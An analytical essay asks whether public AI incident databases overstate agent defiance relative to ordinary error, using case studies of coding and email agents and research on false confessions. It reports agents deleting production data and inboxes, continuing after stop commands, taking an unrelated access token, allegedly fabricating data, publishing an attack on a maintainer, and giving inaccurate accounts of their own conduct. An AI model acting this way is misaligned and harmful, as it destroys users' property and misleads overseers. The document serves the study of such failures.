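# Do public records of AI agent failures overstate defiance and understate ordinary error?

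## What is the public record of AI agent failures, and what could be wrong with it?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending email, as well as producing text. Companies and private users now give agents work on code, files and accounts, and some of that work goes wrong. Suppose an agent deletes a company's database. The owner asks for an explanation, and thousands of people share the agent's long admission that it ignored its instructions. Suppose another agent puts a bug into a billing page, and a programmer fixes it the next morning without telling anyone. Only the deletion is likely to reach a newspaper, an incident database or a policy debate.

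If most failures look like the bug and most famous failures look like the deletion, people who learn about agents from the news will overestimate how often agents defy their users. This suspicion is reasonable, but it combines several claims that need different evidence, and four terms help to separate them. A *competence failure* is harm that occurs because the agent misunderstood, forgot, lacked information or made an error. A *disposition failure* is harm that occurs because the agent tends to act against instructions or limits that it has understood. A *confession* is an agent's account of what it did wrong and why, written after the event and usually on request. The *incident record* is the public body of AI failures reported in databases, news, social media posts and company disclosures.

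The balance between defiance and ordinary error matters to a wider dispute about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread and be controlled much as earlier general-purpose technologies were. People who share this view expect mostly ordinary faults with ordinary remedies, while their opponents take defiant agents as early signs of something worse. A record that exaggerates defiance would mislead these opponents. The record could also miss the gravest cases, which would falsely reassure everyone else.

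An agent's failure can result from error, defiance or both. Suppose a user tells an agent to leave the live database alone and the agent deletes it. The instruction may have dropped out of the text the model was working from, so the agent could not have defied it. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy. It may also have had the instruction in view, identified the database correctly and deleted it anyway to finish its task. Or the causes may have combined, with a general readiness to push past obstacles doing damage only because the agent had the wrong target.

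An outsider often cannot tell whether an agent failed because of a learned bad tendency or because it misread a request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a causal chain. System factors, such as training and the developer's standing instructions, make some failures more likely. Contextual factors, such as an unclear task or excessive permissions, set them off, and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request, come last. A learned bad tendency would be a system factor and a misreading would be a cognitive error, and a single incident can involve both. To find out which causes were at work, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public databases seldom contain any of this, or the agent's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it acts),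 so the cause of many public cases is unknown.

### The two main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers and editors. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in it in the first half of 2026. These incidents came from 5,866 submissions. Named contributors, 123 in all, sent 4,932 of the submissions, and anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most submissions were news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Contributors usually read an article about a failure and pass it on, though a few look for failures using keyword alerts and searches.

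Human editors then decide how to classify the article. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. An editor looks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To test causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Ten articles about one deleted database count as ten reports but one incident. The two counts are easy to confuse. The number in the title of *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, is a count of reports and is about four times the number of incidents.

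The guide also normally excludes model errors that never leave testing or private drafting, routine outages, and ordinary inconvenience. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage, so an agent whose own permission check blocks a deletion would usually leave no entry. The programmer's bug is therefore missing because nobody submits it, and if somebody did, an editor would probably reject it unless it had a documented consequence, such as customers paying the wrong amount. The missing submission is a reporting bias, but the editor's rejection would follow from the purpose of the database, which is to collect harms rather than mistakes.

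The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), a project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is almost entirely automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure in use since November 2024, which includes no step for a human editor. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that touch on AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the summary and checks whether the monitor already has the event.

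The OECD's *AIM* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, which is a wide category. In November 2026 AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in total, up from the 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards that Mengesha and colleagues had recorded some months before. Its entries for two days that month included a forecast of job losses in Germany, Microsoft's lobbying over data-centre components, and a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he got back. The forecast would normally be outside the scope of the AIID guide, which excludes forecasts without an event.

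AIM's automated system can also count one event more than once. It collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. AIM could easily count an agent failure twice if the failure returns to the news three weeks later, when the company publishes its investigation. Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in AIM than in AIID, and more "composite narratives", which are articles about a pattern rather than a single event. The two databases also do not check each other very well, since both rely mainly on news and probably share many sources. Wei and Heim (2025) reported in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that no consensus definition of "incident" had emerged by July 2025.

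Agents account for a small part of the public record of AI failures. In an MIT incident tracker, which uses a language model to classify AIID's reports, deepfake video is the most common purpose of the systems involved. The classifier also tags about half of all incidents as intentionally caused. The largest risk domain in the same data is malicious actors, and most of that is fraud, so the tag should not be read as evidence that AI systems are defiant. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) put seven of the 109 incidents that AIID added from February to April 2026 under agentic and workflow failures. Most of the seven involved lost data or an outage. Any argument from AIID about how agents misbehave rests on a few dozen cases at best, and it would still have to establish what caused them.

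### Selection, mislabelling and counts read as rates

People who distrust the incident record tend to make three claims together: that vivid cases get reported more often, that reporters and readers blame the wrong cause, and that commentators treat a collection of cases as a measure of danger. Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

*Selection* is distortion that arises because some kinds of failure have a higher reporting probability, the chance of becoming public, than others. Atherton and McGregor, who run AIID, write that spectacular events, prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language reporting are likely to be overrepresented, while harms inside private organisations may be underrepresented. Mengesha and colleagues say much the same about dramatic events, but McGregor is an author of both works, so the agreement is not quite independent. These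 are also informed judgements, not measurements. A wiped production database is spectacular whether the agent ignored an order or mixed up two folders, so overrepresenting spectacular events does not by itself favour disposition failures over competence failures. Selection would favour disposition failures only if apparent defiance, or the confession, attracted extra attention of its own.

*Mislabelling* is distortion that arises when a reported failure is attributed to the wrong cause. It could occur even in a perfectly representative sample. If every agent failure reached the database, the record would still mislead readers who took each apology as proof of defiance. AIID's own headings are fairly restrained. Atherton groups the seven agentic cases as workflow failures without judging motive, and according to the guide, an incident title is not a finding of technical causation. But a title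 can still suggest a cause. An entry from the next batch describes an agent trying to delete emails "despite stop commands", which sounds like disobedience, but an observer would see the same behaviour if the commands never registered.

The remaining claim concerns arithmetic. For any one kind of failure, the expected number of cases in the record is roughly

count = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

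where *exposure* is the amount of agent use in which the failure could have occurred, such as sessions or tasks, and the failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point in words: a raw count mixes people's propensity to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use.

An invented example shows how the three problems compound. Suppose agents run a million sessions in a year, with 1,000 competence failures and 10 disposition failures. Reporters cover one in a hundred of the competence failures and half of the disposition failures, so the record holds ten of the first and five of the second. Because of this selection, defiance makes up a third of the recorded failures but about 1% of the actual ones. If readers then mistake four of the ten competence failures for defiance, its apparent share rises to nine cases in fifteen.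 If use triples the next year and nothing else changes, that year's record has 45 cases instead of 15, and newspapers report a surge even though the failure rate per session is the same.

If competence and disposition failures arise in the same sessions, comparing their shares cancels out exposure and leaves the ratio of their true rates multiplied by the ratio of their reporting probabilities. Whether a claim about the mix of failures holds therefore depends on selection and mislabelling, while whether agents are dangerous, or becoming more so, also depends on exposure.

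### Why a count needs a denominator

Aviation deaths can be measured as a rate because the number of passenger miles flown is known. The AI Incident Database, in explaining its purpose, cites an 81-fold fall in air fatalities per passenger mile since 1970. A bare list of crashes would hide much of that improvement, because people fly much more than they did in 1970.

In an example about chatbots rather than agents, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm involved a system encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. Matching database entries rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025 in AIID, and from eight to 77 in AIM. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, AIM's 77 entries came down to three individual cases, compared with one the year before.

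They then estimated the totals from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use. Bad conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the bad share fell from around 60% to around a third. The estimate is rough, though still a much better basis for a view than "eight to 77". It applies OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and when the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their model gave only 59% weight to the explanation that harm per conversation fell while use grew.

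An incident rate also needs the right denominator. The OECD says on AIM's page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share controls for how much journalists write about AI, which is useful for studying journalism but not much help in estimating risk per use. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly tracks 14 themes as proportions of coverage. The OECD is less careful in its *AI Incidents* overview, which describes an "exponential increase in AI incidents" in the same sentence that calls the reported cases a likely small subset of all incidents.

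The count also depends on how editors work. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gave AIID's size as over 750 incidents, so the collection roughly doubled in under two years, and some of that growth came from editors searching old news. The following *AI Incident Roundup*, covering May to July (Atherton, 2026), describes a cluster of Kosovo cases that are in the database largely because Atherton decided to look there. The same roundup lists 11 of its 148 new entries under agents and cybersecurity combined, compared with 12 of 109 in the comparable groups the previous quarter. The lower share may not reflect a decline in agent incidents, because the categories are editorial groupings, the 148 entries include those from the Kosovo research, and Atherton notes that several agent cases from late July missed the cutoff.

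Mengesha and colleagues still treat the count of documented harms as a lower bound on the true amount, provided duplicates are removed. They also argue that trends remain valid if the reporting bias is constant, because the bias cancels when one period is compared with another. That argument looks weak for agents if people have only recently started looking for and sharing confessions, since the probability of reporting would then have changed along with the count.

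For most AI harms, usage data either do not exist or are not public. Even with full access, it is not obvious what to count for agents. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. There is almost no such opportunity in a session where an agent answers a question about a file, and much more in one where it runs overnight with permission to delete the file, but counting sessions would weight the two equally.

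## What happened in the best-known cases, and who said why?

In the best-known agent failures, somebody gives an agent a small job, and the agent destroys data that had little to do with it. The public explanations vary much more. Some owners post the agent's confession, others blame themselves, and companies tend to announce a bug or a permission that somebody set too broadly. Several cases have both a confession and a sober explanation.

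### Replit and Gemini CLI, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-English requests. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was testing it in a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his production database, the live one that an application depends on. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version because it had destroyed them all.

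The rollback worked. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. In his own posts, which LatestLY reproduced, he wrote only that Replit "was wrong", but in its headline LatestLY accused the agent of lying. The Stack quoted a passage, apparently from Replit's documentation, which says that a rollback includes database changes. Nobody outside Replit can tell whether the agent had this information in its context.

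The agent called the deletion a catastrophic error of judgement and, Tom's Hardware reported, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. The fixes suggest that the freeze had been a request in a chat with no technical barrier to enforce it, but they do not explain why the agent ran the command during the freeze.

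The most damaging allegation against Replit's agent, that it fabricated data to hide its deletion of a database, is also the least certain. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* states that the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error", meaning the deletion. The headline of The Register's report, as it appears in Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*, links the fake data to bugs instead. Inventing records to make a faulty program look finished is different from hiding a deletion. Arthur's blog post, *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug*, gives the cover-up version and adds a figure of about 4,000 fake users, without a source. A language model wrote the OECD's version, so neither account is strong evidence of a cover-up.

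A few days after Lemkin's posts, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that works through typed commands, destroyed Anuraag Gupta's files. Gupta was a product lead at a cybersecurity firm who described himself as a curious product manager rather than a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. Vanlightly's *Remediation* reports that Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder he was working in and move its contents to a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and began moving files there.

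According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, these moves overwrote all but one of the files. This can happen on Windows because moving a file to a folder that does not exist may rename the file to the folder's name. The next file moved then takes the same name and replaces it.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had failed Gupta "completely and catastrophically" and admitted "gross incompetence". It also wrote that it had sent the files to an unknown location, which is inconsistent with having overwritten them. A commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail* noticed that the agent's account made no technical sense. Gupta gave a better account in his own post-mortem, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which reached 304 points on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. An editor's note in the AI Incident Database's entry links to what he presented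 as the full session log.

In the Gemini CLI case, the confession and the owner's explanation both describe a blunder by the agent. The story spread without anyone needing to mistake a competence failure for defiance, although the confession did supply headlines such as WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025). It is less clear what Google fixed, because OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines Gupta's data loss with a security hole that let attackers extract data, and mentions urgent patches without specifying which problem they addressed.

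### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue directs work at Meta on alignment, which is making AI systems do what people intend. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through a chat. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

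Yue's explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026), is that the agent had lost the instruction. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time. When a session exceeds that limit, the software condenses the older part, which is called compaction. Yue had tried the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the order to wait was lost. If she is right, the agent did not defy the order.

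That explanation covers Yue's first instruction, but she sent more while the deletion was under way. Her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next three minutes, while the agent kept running commands. The loss of older text does not easily explain why it continued, because these messages were new.

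Yue's messages may have waited in a queue while the commands ran. Readers quoted by Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", and none of her messages was that word alone. Alternatively, the model may have received the messages and carried on. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that the public has neither session logs nor a post-mortem from OpenClaw's makers, so this part of the case remains unresolved.

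Gizmodo reported that the agent then confessed to defiance, writing that it remembered the order not to delete anything without approval and had "violated" it. This conflicts with Yue's account, in which the agent had lost the order and so could not have had it in mind while deleting. The agent could have learned of the order again afterwards, for instance from her complaint, and agreed with her.

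Some details remain in dispute. CoClaw writes that Yue had encouraged the agent to be proactive, but in a reply quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one. Fortune (2026) reported that she lost her entire inbox, while a command in the screenshot targets mail from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep.

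Yue called the episode a rookie mistake and said she had become overconfident, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her job probably helped the story spread at least as much as the agent's confession did, because people would find an alignment director running to her own computer funny with or without the confession.

### PocketOS, April 2026

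Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent encountered a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and the backups seemed to be lost with it.

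Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent admitted error, writing that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also admitted disobedience, writing that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as the agent going on the record.

The main rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks changes in code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent had to argue that the deletion was far worse than the commands the rule names. Still, nobody had asked it to delete anything. Even if the volume had belonged to staging, the agent would have exceeded its task and used a token meant for other work. In the PocketOS case, the agent seems to have been both wrong about its target and willing to push past an obstacle.

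Crane calls the event a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, though his headline makes this easy to miss. He leaves the model's share for a later article. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes two of his technical claims. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed but PocketOS's had the broadest scope, and concedes that the token-creation flow did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies offsite.

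Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and he and his customers rebuilt bookings from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the route the agent used had no such delay. Railway extended the delay to that route and to backups, and promised to make token permissions clearer. When it reported the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

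Railway and Crane each have reason to stress the other's part, and an explanation based on the model alone suits neither of them. Arthur suggests another cause, that Cursor had condensed the safety rules so much that they no longer constrained the agent. He gives no evidence for this, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions it. But Cursor's software has failed to restrain an agent before. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the mode that was supposed to enforce such limits.

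Crane's post drew about 6.5 million views on X, according to Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds*. On Hacker News, *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below* received 407 comments in six hours, one of which called it immature to demand a confession from software. The Verge warned readers in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* that some details came from the chatbot itself. PC Gamer's headline, listed by the AI Incident Database, described the agent as "cheerfully" admitting its violations.

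The databases' accounts were calmer than the headlines. The AI Incident Database describes the task, the token and the deletion without assigning a motive. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* even calls the deletion a mistake that followed from misinterpreting a routine task. It also reports a 30-hour outage, which may be a misreading, since Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data.

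### Cases explained mainly by owners and companies

DataTalks.Club, which runs free data courses, lost its whole production system on the night of 26 February 2026. Its course platform held two and a half years of homework and projects. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, described the loss in a newsletter post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata, 2026). He was moving another website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built. His agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

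Grigorev had also changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building duplicates. He noticed, stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old files across. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent then said it would run Terraform's destroy command because this would be cleaner than removing items individually. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run. The command removed the database, the servers and the automatic snapshots.

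When Grigorev asked where the database was, the agent answered that it had been deleted. He quoted no self-criticism from the agent and blamed himself, writing, "This incident was my fault". AWS found a snapshot that he could not see and restored the database after 24 hours. He now keeps backups outside Terraform, tests every night that he can restore them, stores the state file online and runs all Terraform commands himself.

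Software engineer Bruno Lemos reportedly lost data in a similar way in July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Reportedly Deleted Software Engineer's Production Database During Local Testing*, he asked GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data to use in local tests. The agent ran the project's test suite and then a cleanup that emptied the users table and any tables that depended on it. The address for the test database pointed to the live one. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes his screenshot, in which this agent, too, admits that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". it-daily's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files* adds that he was using Full Access mode, which gives the agent wide freedom to run commands.

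OpenAI's public explanation mostly concerned another user's case. Three days before Lemos, the investor Matt Shumer had posted that the same model deleted almost all the files on his Mac. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that file deletions usually happened when the model tried to point $HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal folder is, at a temporary folder and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This is consistent with what happened on Shumer's Mac but cannot explain what happened to Lemos's table. The AI Incident Database's summary of the Lemos case nevertheless ends with OpenAI's general response to deletion reports, so a hurried reader could easily apply the explanation to both cases.

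The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI promised extra safeguards, a push towards safer permission settings and a full post-mortem. Sottiaux called the deletions an "honest mistake", which is a claim about the model's disposition from the company that sells it. But according to eWeek, OpenAI's own tests showed that GPT-5.6 was somewhat more likely than its predecessor to alter unrelated files during a task, though serious failures remained uncommon. A model can tend to overreach and still make an honest mistake about which folder it is deleting.

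Google's Antigravity, another coding agent, wiped a user's D: drive in late 2025, when a command meant to clear a project's cache ran on the top level of the drive instead. The user published the agent's reply, in which it said it was horrified and deeply sorry. Another Antigravity user posted a *Critical Bug Report* on Google's developer forum after losing every table in a database. The agent's reply in that case was much less emotional, and said that it had tried to reset an administrator's password and had inadvertently deleted the tables and data.

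The clearest dispute between outsiders and an operator involves Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. In December 2025, an AWS service that shows customers their costs went down for 13 hours in part of China. The Financial Times reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said it had since required peer review for production access. The broad permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did.

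### An attack that needed no confession

In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice.

In the deletion cases, the agent wrote its explanation after the damage was done. In the matplotlib case, the agent did the damage by publishing a personal attack. Confusing two folders could not have produced that attack, and readers don't have to trust the agent's account of its motives to know that it published one. Doubts about confessions are therefore no reason to discount the case.

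The cause still needs investigation, because an agent's operator may not have set any limit for it to defy, or may have given it a combative persona that makes attacks more likely.

### Similar failures with different explanations

The deletion cases compare as follows.

| Case | How the agent came to destroy the data | The agent's account | Main public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | It could reach production during a freeze | Panic and bad judgement | Lemkin: it ignored orders; Masad: missing separation |
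| Gemini CLI | It missed a failed command | "Gross incompetence" | Gupta: it hallucinated |
| Yue's inbox | It probably lost an instruction | It remembered the order and broke it | Yue: compaction and overconfidence |
| PocketOS | It guessed the target and used a broad token | It guessed and broke its rules | Crane: Cursor and Railway failed |
| DataTalks.Club | It used the wrong state file | A flat statement | Grigorev: his own fault |
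| Lemos's table | The test address led to live data | It ran the tests by mistake | OpenAI: a general statement on deletions |
| Antigravity's drive | A cleanup command hit the wrong folder | Horror and apology | The user: the agent's command and apology |
| Kiro | It had excessive permissions | None published | Amazon: user error |

The PocketOS case and Lemos's case are the most useful to compare. In both, an agent ran a destructive command that nobody had requested, apparently assuming it would affect only test data, and hit production. Crane described the PocketOS agent as breaking every rule it had, while Lemos described an agent that ran the wrong tests. However, the PocketOS agent also went looking for a token. The DataTalks.Club case is less similar, because Grigorev had asked for a deletion and watched the agent announce the command. These differences justify some of the difference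 in blame.

Arthur takes a stronger view of Replit and PocketOS. He argues that the model was rarely the real fault and that ordinary engineering, such as permissions and backups, failed. For Replit, he writes, the agent's write access to production is "the entire incident". He is right that stricter permissions would have prevented the damage, but they would have done so whether the agent was confused or defiant. Preventing a failure is separate from explaining why the agent acted as it did, and the companies' fixes mostly address prevention.

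These cases show that technically similar events can receive quite different public explanations. There are only a few of them, and they were chosen for being well known, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

They are also poor evidence that stories spread because of a confession. The first line of Shumer's post described an accident, and by one count 4.5 million people saw the post, not far short of Crane's 6.5 million. Report counts in the AI Incident Database are no better as a measure of reach. The database lists three reports for PocketOS, four for Lemos and one for Gemini CLI.

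## Does an agent's confession show why it failed?

The Gemini CLI confession is probably wrong about what happened to the files, and the Yue confession is probably wrong about whether the agent remembered the order it was given. These are important errors, but a confession that contains one can still identify the right command or rule, so its value as evidence depends on which part is used.

### How an agent writes a confession

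Suppose a user finds the database gone and asks, "Why did you ignore my code freeze?" The agent's software adds this message to the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the commands the agent ran and their output. It then sends all of this text to the model, or a condensed version if the session is long. The model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, continuing the text in a way that its training makes likely.

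That training included many examples of people explaining themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that such examples teach a model how to act as if it introspects, whether or not it does. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanation of its answer is unlikely to come from real introspection, because the model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no access to information about that process.

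An agent's confession can also draw on the user's question. A user who asks "Why did you ignore my code freeze?" has already said that the agent ignored it, and the model can write a fluent apology by agreeing.

A confession may describe what the agent did, restate the rules it was under, and claim a motive. An investigator can check the actions against the command history, the cloud provider's records and whatever remains on the disk. Checking the rules requires the instruction files and, more importantly, the exact text the software sent to the model just before the damage. Logs don't record motives, so if the agent writes that it panicked, the investigator will find only a command and the time it ran.

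If an agent's confession quotes a rule accurately, the rule was almost certainly available to the agent when it wrote the confession, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a company's particular wording by chance. But the agent may have reopened the instruction file to answer, or the user may have pasted the rule into the complaint. The PocketOS agent's quotation of its rules therefore doesn't show whether it had them available when it sent the deletion command.

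Researchers who collect confessions from social media face the same limit. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) value shared transcripts because they record actual interactions rather than just discussion of them. An authentic transcript is good evidence of what an agent did and wrote, but the agent's explanation may still be false. The researchers sensibly instruct the model that scores the posts to assume a mundane error when in doubt, but a screenshot of an apology contains little evidence to resolve that doubt.

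### Agents accept blame for errors they did not make

The most direct evidence on false admission comes from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 365 tasks, an agent completes some work correctly or inherits correct work, then receives a message blaming that work for a later problem. The agent can't access the facts that would refute the accusation, but the workspace contains good reasons to keep the work as it is. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

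Mao and colleagues ran 14 models in Claude Code and measured how often each accepted at least part of the blame. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 3.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 8.7%. The rate was 29% for Grok 4.5, 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 69% for Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model. Another model scored the runs. It agreed with human experts about acceptance of blame in 85% of the runs they audited, so small differences between models mean little.

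Some agents went on to break the work. In one task, a manager blamed a fault on a website's security certificate setting. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but it removed the setting anyway.

Agents' readiness to accept blame also changed with the surrounding software, even though the blame was false in every case. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it in 41% of runs in Claude Code and in 55% in another agent program, Hermes. When the researchers added a rule requiring new, checkable evidence before any reversal of verified work, the combined rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 fell from 39% to 17%.

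These results don't transfer directly to the famous cases, where the data really was gone and the agent had usually run the command that deleted it. Another difference is that Mao and colleagues tested whether agents admit to faulty work, while the dispute over PocketOS or Replit is about why the agent acted. Still, an agent that wrongly accepts that it broke something could presumably also accept that it did so on purpose, particularly when its owner has just said so.

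The same confession could be much better evidence from one model than from another. Suppose that one agent failure in a hundred involves defiance, and that defiant agents admit it 90% of the time. Suppose also that agents that merely blundered confess to defiance as often as GPT-5.6 Sol accepted false blame, 41% of the time. Then only about 2% of confessions to defiance would be true. At Sonnet 5's rate of 3.5%, about 20% would be true. These results are only illustrations, because the first two numbers are invented and the models' rates come from a different kind of admission.

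The user's tone may also matter. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to be warmer. The warmer versions' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher on plain questions, and 12.1 points higher when the user stated a false belief and also expressed emotion. The study tested factual questions in chat, so it only indirectly supports the idea that an agent gives an angry owner a more abject confession.

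A model's agreement with a user is also weak evidence of what information the model holds. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined 12 open models and found that a small set of internal components signals that a statement is false, even when the model is under pressure to agree with it. Silencing these components in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, raised its rate of agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81% but barely changed its factual accuracy. Pandey studied claims about the world, but if the same holds for claims about a model's own conduct, an agent could agree that it was defiant while holding information that contradicts this.

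Sharp self-criticism isn't strong evidence of insight either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers, then told them the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices. The models blamed something outside themselves in only four of 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4 named its own stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy of the six (23%) and the highest stated confidence (88%). The study is small, with only three texts, and it classified the explanations by keyword search. But it does show that a model can describe a fault well after someone points it out and still be bad at the task.

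### What models can report about themselves

A model's explanation can still contain some information about how it makes decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps predict what it will do. For example, one model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

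Across 7,000 such pairs and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the explanations improved predictions by 11% to 37% of the maximum possible amount. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five of the study's predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the vehicle continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, which showed that this plausible principle had not governed its choice.

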